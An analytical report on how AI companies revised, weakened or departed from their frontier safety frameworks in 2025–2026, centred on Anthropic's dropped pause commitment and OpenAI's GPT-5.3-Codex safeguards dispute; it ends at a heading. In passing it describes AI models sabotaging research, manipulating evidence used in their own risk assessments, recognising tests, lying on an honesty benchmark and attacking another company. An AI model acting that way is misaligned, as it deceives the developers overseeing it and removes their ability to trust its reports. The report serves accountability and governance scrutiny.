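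Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the standard version of a model doesn't show. If somebody trains a model further on virology papers, for instance, it may become more useful for making a biological weapon. A company that tests only the standard version could miss this.

Adler said he was "overall happy" to see an update and noted that none was strictly required. Goldman and Kahn's article includes no reply from OpenAI about the fine-tuning tests and gives no reason for their removal. The charge that OpenAI removed them quietly therefore rests mostly on the word of one former employee, though he knew the subject well.

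In the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It announced the change and said it would instead address the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models. This disclosure allowed experts to debate whether the change was wise. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake. A safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

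### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and each later level by the time it reached the one before. The promise was meant to stop the company from building a more dangerous model before deciding what would count as too dangerous. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, replaced it with a looser promise to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever Anthropic moved to a new set of safeguards.

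Anthropic described this change differently in two places. In the changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it openly stated that it had decided "not to maintain" the old commitment because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels and keeping the commitment would add needless complexity. But in the March 2025 entry on its public updates page, Anthropic referred to "minor updates" and listed the new commitment without mentioning the one it had dropped.

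A journalist raised the matter on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic's changelog dates the decision to March 2025, so this answer was at best incomplete. The company later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the new policy omitted the "warning sign evaluations" also promised in 2023, which were tests to show when a model was getting close to that level.

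Of the 2025 cases, this one best fits the definition of a quiet revision. Readers of the web page would have learned that Anthropic had made a new promise, but they had to follow the link to the marked-up policy to find out that it had given up a stricter one.

### A security standard narrowed before a launch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It changed which thieves the company had to be able to stop under the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for, or under pressure from, a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

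Anthropic called this a "minor revision" on its web page but described it accurately, and gave its reasons in the changelog. It said the biological and chemical danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt or technique that gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also said few employees could steal the model. For models that automate AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing it.

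One outside critic argued that if a "sophisticated insider" was anyone with access to systems that process the model's weights, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff, and nobody outside the company knew how large. The critic also argued that another developer or a hostile state might steal the model for some other purpose, and the weights could then spread. The critic suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time.

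The dates fit that suspicion, but they also fit less damaging explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. The revision came late, but Anthropic was fairly open about it. It stated the change, gave the old wording and explained its reasons, so the only thing it can have played down is the size of the change. Whether "minor" is a fair description depends on whether the exclusion covered a few dozen people or most of the company's engineers.

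xAI's capability thresholds are harder to classify because they disappeared between a draft of its framework and the final version of August 2025. A company publishes a draft so that it can change it, and dropping a proposal is less serious than dropping a commitment. Still, anyone who had praised xAI on the strength of the draft would have needed to know that the thresholds hadn't survived.

### Small changes to Anthropic's policy in 2026

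After the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic revised the RSP four times in just over three months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and version 3.4 on 8 July. Some of the changes between these two versions weaken the policy, and others strengthen it.

| Subject | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | AI progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help | Progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much | States the change and argues for it |
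| Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Model significantly helps a capable team cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | Model can replace a scarce world-class expert, for harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Says only that the new wording better tracks the threat |
| Who sees unredacted Risk Reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | States the change and gives reasons |
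| Unreleased models that a Risk Report must cover | Those that add significant risk in any category with a threshold | Those that add significant risk from misalignment or automated research | No direct mention |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust must approve | States the change |
| Redactions in public reports | No duty to reveal them | Anthropic must reveal that each one exists | States the change |

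The threshold for automated AI research is harder to reach in version 3.4 than in version 3.1. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools restored it to its former pace. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, which could have met the threshold in version 3.1, but it would not meet the one in version 3.4 because progress would be no faster than before.

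More depends on this threshold than on most others. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic's conditional promises to delay development mostly apply to highly capable models. The compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports also applies to them. Raising the threshold may postpone all these duties.

Anthropic defends the change by saying the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. If progress is steady, it may well stay steady. That is a fair argument about speed, but the policy gives another reason for caution at this level. AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, which could be a great deal even if overall progress stayed level. Models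 that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold, but this covers only the extreme case.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. The early warning threshold may not be the one that Anthropic rewrote, but a company has more to gain from changing a threshold when its models are close to it.

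It is hard to say whether the new threshold for chemical and biological weapons is stricter. It covers more weapons, because the harm required has dropped from far worse than COVID-19 to roughly as bad. But it also seems to require more help from the model, which must now do the job of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's changelog gives the purpose of the new wording but not its overall effect. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed that the thresholds had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. The added detail makes them more precise but also gives a company more conditions it can judge unmet.

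The change in who sees the unredacted reports matters because the policy relies on employees to notice if the public version hides too much. Two hundred readers would have been less than a tenth of Anthropic's staff in late 2025. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely. Other staff with regular clearance still get a version with minimal redactions.

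The change to the coverage of unreleased models is small, but it comes closest to the definition of a quiet revision. Under version 3.1, an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally could fall within a Risk Report because of its chemical or biological capabilities. Version 3.4 mentions only misalignment and automated research. The nearest explanation in the changelog is the version 3.3 entry, which says that Anthropic "refines" its approach to separate updates on individual models.

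There is a sensible reason for the change, since outsiders can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon, though someone who stole it could. Anthropic also didn't hide the new text, since it publishes the policy in full and offered marked-up copies of versions 3.1 to 3.3. Readers could also look for an explanation in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on changes to the RSP and another on which unreleased models it covers. But someone relying on the changelog alone would probably have missed the change.

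Some revisions also strengthened the policy. In April, version 3.2 required Anthropic to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly and gave the trust its say over outside reviewers. In March, the company had published a broader policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, which added channels for complaints and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. The duty to reveal redactions is a smaller gain, because Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already did so.

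### Do revisions get less attention than launches?

A company may weaken a safety commitment quietly, in the sense that the change gets much less publicity than the original promise. If so, the company could keep much of the reputational benefit of a commitment that no longer exists. Measuring this difference in coverage properly would require choosing a set of news outlets in advance and counting their stories about the framework in the week after its launch and the week after each revision.

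The headline of Goldman and Kahn's article was about persuasion, the change OpenAI had explained. Four people in the article commented specifically on that decision, whereas only Adler mentioned the fine-tuning tests, in a single paragraph. This suggests that even reporters who cover a revision will concentrate on the parts the company points out, though it is only one article, and persuasion may have interested readers more because of its connection with elections.

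A short notice is weak evidence that a company has something to hide, judging by a rough comparison of entries on Anthropic's updates page. In October 2024 the company used more than 1,000 words to describe the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning, while its May 2025 entry on the narrower security standard has 45. But the entry for version 3.2, which strengthened outside review, has only 39. Anthropic apparently writes briefly about small revisions whether they strengthen or weaken its commitments. The length of an entry may also have little to do with how much of it anyone read.

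The dates of the complaints also suggest that a product launch prompted readers to return to Anthropic's policy, when the new wording was already in force. Adler objected to OpenAI's change within a day, when the whole framework was news. The journalist's article about the ASL-4 promise came more than seven weeks after Anthropic dropped the promise, and the criticism of the security standard came nine days after Anthropic revised it. Both appeared within about a day of the Claude Opus 4 launch. Other people may have noticed the changes sooner without saying so publicly.

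### Who keeps track?

The Midas Project, the watchdog that checked the Seoul promises, runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies. METR keeps a list of frameworks and their versions, and its comparisons quote the documents at length, which preserves wording that a company might later replace. Periodic comparisons will still miss a clause that a company adds and removes between editions.

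METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for companies. Its August edition had sections on when a company should reassess its framework and what the reassessment should contain. The November edition added a section for a changelog.

Individuals still do much of this monitoring in their own time. The critic of Anthropic's security change called such criticism time-consuming and costly, and said they had other concerns about AI companies that they had never published. If that is common, the known cases are only some of the quiet revisions, and a lack of reported changes to a company's framework doesn't prove that it is unchanged.

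The sample is also skewed towards Anthropic because, to its credit, the company keeps old versions of its framework online and records its reasons for changing them, so critics can compare the texts line by line. Critics would find much less at a company that replaced its framework without keeping the old one. The larger number of known cases at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that it revises its commitments more quietly than other companies do.

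### Telling adaptation from retreat

Besides the immaturity of testing, companies have another good reason to revise their frameworks, which is that they learn more about a risk as their models get closer to posing it. Even an unbiased company would sometimes conclude, shortly before a release, that a requirement was too strict. Williams and Freund, writing about version 3.0 of the RSP, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

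A company retreating under commercial pressure would make the same arguments as one revising its commitments in good faith. A changelog can help readers distinguish the two if it shows the old text beside the new, indicates whether the change makes the rule stricter or looser, and includes a reason that others can check. Anthropic's explanation of its AI research threshold does most of this. A critic can construct a case, work out how each version would treat it, and decide whether the company's argument holds, which isn't possible with a reason like "better track the threat model of concern".

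Changelog headings can also obscure a weakened commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their outputs. Anthropic's stated reason in the changelog was that those models hadn't reached potentially harmful levels of ability. But the explanation appears under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", so someone skimming the headings would not have guessed that the company had removed a commitment.

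Anthropic keeps a better record of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap than of changes to its RSP. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has met or significantly changed. One such goal, set in February 2026, was to develop by 1 January 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The company says it met the goal on 6 October 2026, and readers can compare that claim with the original wording. Anthropic could easily preserve commitments deleted from the RSP in the same way, on a single page.

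A company can give a well-argued reason for a change and still be using it as a pretext, so readers also need to look at the pattern of changes over several years. If the changes nearly always loosen the company's rules, and tend to come just before a model would have triggered those rules, its explanations deserve less trust. Small changes can also add up to a large one that doesn't appear in any single change log entry. Readers can catch this only by comparing the latest version with the first as well as with the previous one.

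Timing could be the easiest problem to fix. If Anthropic had published the May 2025 security change a few weeks earlier, while the old standard still applied to Claude Opus 4, critics could have asked how many employees the exclusion covered.

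## Was dropping Anthropic's pause commitment a broken promise or a correction?

Anthropic's RSP used to commit the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards they required. The company dropped this pause commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It had good reasons to think the old rule wouldn't work. But Anthropic had let many people, including some of its own employees, understand the rule as a firm promise.

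### The promise and its escape clause

The commitment appeared in large bold type on the second page of version 1.0, from September 2023. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 2.0, a year later, loosened several other rules but kept this one. In the changelog for that version, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

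Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through both versions. In version 1.0 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 made it much broader, so that a rival's ordinary carelessness could release Anthropic from its promise. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

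Anthropic's staff seem to have seldom stressed this to outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who had called RSPs "pauses done right", once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Mowshowitz collects this exchange and others like it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus's sailors bound him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

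Habryka's memories of private conversations are hard to check, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely confirmed the general picture. Thomas wrote that much of the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

### What version 3.0 changed

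Anthropic now distinguishes between protections it will provide regardless of what its rivals do and protections it thinks the whole industry needs. Its own plans are fairly modest. For chemical and biological weapons, for instance, it promises protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far more demanding. A company whose AI could automate the work of a large research team should make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require Level 4 on a security scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic presented some of these demands as its own commitments in the old policy, but now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

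The company also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old rules, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so readers lost less information than it might seem. Still, the timing fits the suspicion that companies loosen rules as their models get close to triggering them.

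Version 3.0 does still include some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
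| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in the situation Anthropic was most worried about, a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

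Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. It describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets, "not hard commitments". If the company thinks the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its Risk Report must describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The old escape clause called for a similar disclosure.

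Version 3.0 requires outside review of reports on highly capable models when those reports are heavily redacted. When Anthropic released it, the company said its current models did not yet require this review, though it was running trials.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company admitted in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

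Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to be clearer. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that by the time one ends, more powerful models are available. A pause based on this kind of evidence would have been hard to defend to governments, which Anthropic believed were prioritizing growth and competitiveness.

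The most detailed defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the next safety levels seemed to require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

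Karnofsky adds that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His testimony is useful because it is partly unflattering to his employer. Removing the consequence makes an honest assessment easier, but it also means that less depends on the assessment. Anthropic could have dealt with the same problem by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

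Karnofsky's account partly differs from the company's. Anthropic lists the political climate among its reasons, whereas he considers that old news and says the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws. Anthropic describes the race as a collective action problem, but he doubts that it is, because some close competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right about those competitors, Anthropic's promise to delay when all its rivals have strong protections is unlikely to take effect.

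The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic that month probably didn't cause the change, though Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the two. Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Thomas said that staff had been able to read something similar for at least three months. The dispute could still have affected when the board approved the final text, which Mowshowitz said happened only "very recently".

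### Who relied on the promise?

Mowshowitz and Habryka object that Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years and should not escape the consequences of withdrawing it. They do not argue that Anthropic should have kept the old rule no matter what. Habryka thinks the rule was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the rule.

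Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, put this to Anthropic's staff in more detail. He argued that the company and its employees had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. He also thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the commitments had helped the company raise money. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation because he thought the voluntary commitments had been meant to lead to laws. He declined to discuss fundraising.

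In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. His request for specifics is fair. Anthropic could help settle the matter by asking staff hired between 2023 and early 2026 whether the commitment had influenced them. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic's success through his marriage, which is worth knowing but doesn't refute his arguments.

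Some of the anger comes from an earlier disappointment. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, and later pointed to the RSP as the reason to trust it. Anthropic went on to build some of the most capable models in the world. The pause commitment was published, but the evidence for this earlier promise is mostly private, so outsiders can't easily judge how firm it was.

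### Was the promise conditional all along?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This describes version 2.0 well but is generous to version 1.0, whose escape clause applied only in something close to an imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic also didn't use the escape clause in version 2.0, which applied when a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross a threshold first. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke the clause, but thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans. He also feared that other companies would learn they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics could reply that people might draw the same lesson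 from what Anthropic did instead.

Anthropic relied on its general power to amend the policy. It had never hidden this power, but readers could reasonably expect it to revise the safeguards and thresholds, not remove the duty to pause. Karnofsky disagrees, because he expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. In an earlier article, he had even suggested an escape clause for when a company that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. A diligent reader could have learned from this that he saw the commitments as conditional.

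The policy's bold type and employees' statements would have given most readers a different impression. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to think the RSP committed Anthropic to pause on its own, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He was speaking for himself, but Williams and Freund also found that the company had failed to correct the impression. It's fair to say that Anthropic kept its right to change the policy, under both the law and the policy's text, but still broke a promise to the people it had encouraged to rely on it.

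Anthropic could also have warned them sooner. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to an early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. The company then published two revisions that year without telling the public that the pause commitment was in doubt. A company can't announce every idea its staff debate, and nobody had decided anything yet, but someone considering a job at Anthropic in late 2025 would have wanted to know.

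### Do the new duties constrain Anthropic more?

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk, or drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They preferred the third. They also liked version 3.0's attention to the dangers models can pose before release, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

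But they also thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They expected a much weaker reaction if the company admitted to a serious danger in a Risk Report and carried on than if it broke a promise to pause, which would bring public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

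Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, which is partly why the deletion bothered them less than it did others. They still thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. These promises would be a small burden and do not depend on what rivals do. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models.

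Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked because of its public goals, not the threat of a pause. In his experience, staff built better protections against jailbreaks because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly set that goal. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can have much the same effect, especially if the goals are achievable. If so, the Roadmap should get results without any threat to stop training.

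The Roadmap's early record gives this some support. The two goals Anthropic had met by April 2026 were among the easier ones, since it only had to start some security research projects and write a report on data retention. On 5 May it decided not to set a new data retention goal, saying that other internal processes would be enough. The same day, it moved the deadline for the first phase of the security projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had shifted resources to a broader security effort that it thought would do more good in the meantime.

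That explanation may well be right, but Anthropic postponed the deadline with ten days left. Missing a goal like this doesn't delay any model, but anyone can see the original date and why it changed.

Anthropic did better on a harder goal, which was for an automated system to match its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. It had only "moderate confidence" of meeting this goal but finished almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, as it does for all its Roadmap goals. In October it added a goal to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

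Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, including one with version 3.0 (the first) and another in August 2026. In the August report, Anthropic splits its case on misalignment into eight claims, which makes it easier to dispute a specific part of the reasoning. Anthropic rates unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely", but lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than it believes. By late October, METR was questioning the reports' methodology, a dispute covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the old policy, outsiders had much less of Anthropic's overall reasoning to dispute.

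The new duties have forced Anthropic to explain more, and perhaps to do some safety work sooner, but they give it much less reason to pause.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, which would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

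This is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never slow down alone, and it also weakens one of the arguments for dropping the promise. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Karnofsky had expected that a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. Investors didn't punish Anthropic on the day of the announcement, when its shares rose by 15.9 percent. They may have been reacting to something else, though, and six weeks is much shorter than the pause of several years Karnofsky had in mind.

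In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. A voluntary delay of this kind differs from the old commitment because Anthropic chose when to begin it and will decide when it has done enough. The old policy tied the end of a pause to safeguards the company was supposed to specify in advance.

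In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this delay qualifies is debatable. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Did other companies follow?

Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports seems partly justified. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI, so they may judge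 such changes more harshly than others.

Their finding doesn't show that Anthropic started the trend. Since April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, OpenAI's framework had allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Meta replaced its framework two months after Anthropic's rewrite, which is consistent with imitation, but competition could have pushed both companies the same way. Meta's internal discussions of the new framework would be better evidence than the dates.

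## Where have companies' actions departed from their frameworks, and where have they followed them?

Most of the known departures are failures to publish what companies promised, partly because anyone can notice a missing document. The most serious disputes concern OpenAI's internal safeguards. Outsiders learned of those problems because OpenAI disclosed a gap in February 2026 and its models attacked another company in July. Anthropic and OpenAI have also followed their frameworks when doing so was to their disadvantage.

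### Missing and late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. Google said it had tested the model and described the release as experimental, but the public could already use it. Google's Frontier Safety Framework set no deadline for model cards, so the delay did not clearly breach it. The delay fits less well with Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on its significant new models, though that promise had no deadline either.

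xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card and published one on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but for six weeks outsiders could not see the results. xAI's only framework at the time was a draft that applied to future models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, describes the draft as mostly placeholders. With so little text in force, critics had no framework rule to hold against the Grok 4 release. They had a better complaint about the missing framework, which xAI had promised at Seoul.

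Under its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it names for compliance with California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI is to place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

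The missing tier may matter little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, and the legal document defines its top cyber tier in nearly the same way as that rating. The complaint is stronger for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, so readers can't work out the missing tier from another rating. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, in which case it would have followed its procedure but left the public with no way to check.

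### Tests that came late or didn't stop a release

Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

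Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. It later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If Google did run the extra tests before launch, it met its duty to test and was only slow to publish. But its two answers were hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't confirm when the tests took place.

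xAI's case involves a number. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf than when it only chats.

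If the limit was binding, xAI plainly breached it. But the framework, as METR quoted it, describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize", which gives the company a possible defence. xAI didn't hide the score, and a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyber tests. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

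When a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside the company. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had that rating, without them.

OpenAI largely conceded the facts. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of the model, but only after the use had occurred. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In a note in the same section, it calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

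The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. It mentions long-range autonomy in connection with High cyber ability in the column that explains the danger, but the column that lists the required safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition. A separate table includes a request for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any of the main categories. That request appears beside long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it also covers only autonomous models. Read literally, though, it would apply to GPT-5.3-Codex on two grounds, because OpenAI treated the model as High for both cyber and biology.

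OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had shown none, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. Its system card also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes OpenAI's claim harder to accept, though it doesn't prove the model could run a whole attack alone.

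Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. Their reading of the safeguards column is the better one, and OpenAI could have amended the rule before the launch instead of explaining it in the launch documents. But the reading is still disputed, and as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. California's attorney general would not comment on whether there was an investigation.

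OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. It was still working on a revision at the end of September, nearly eight months later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

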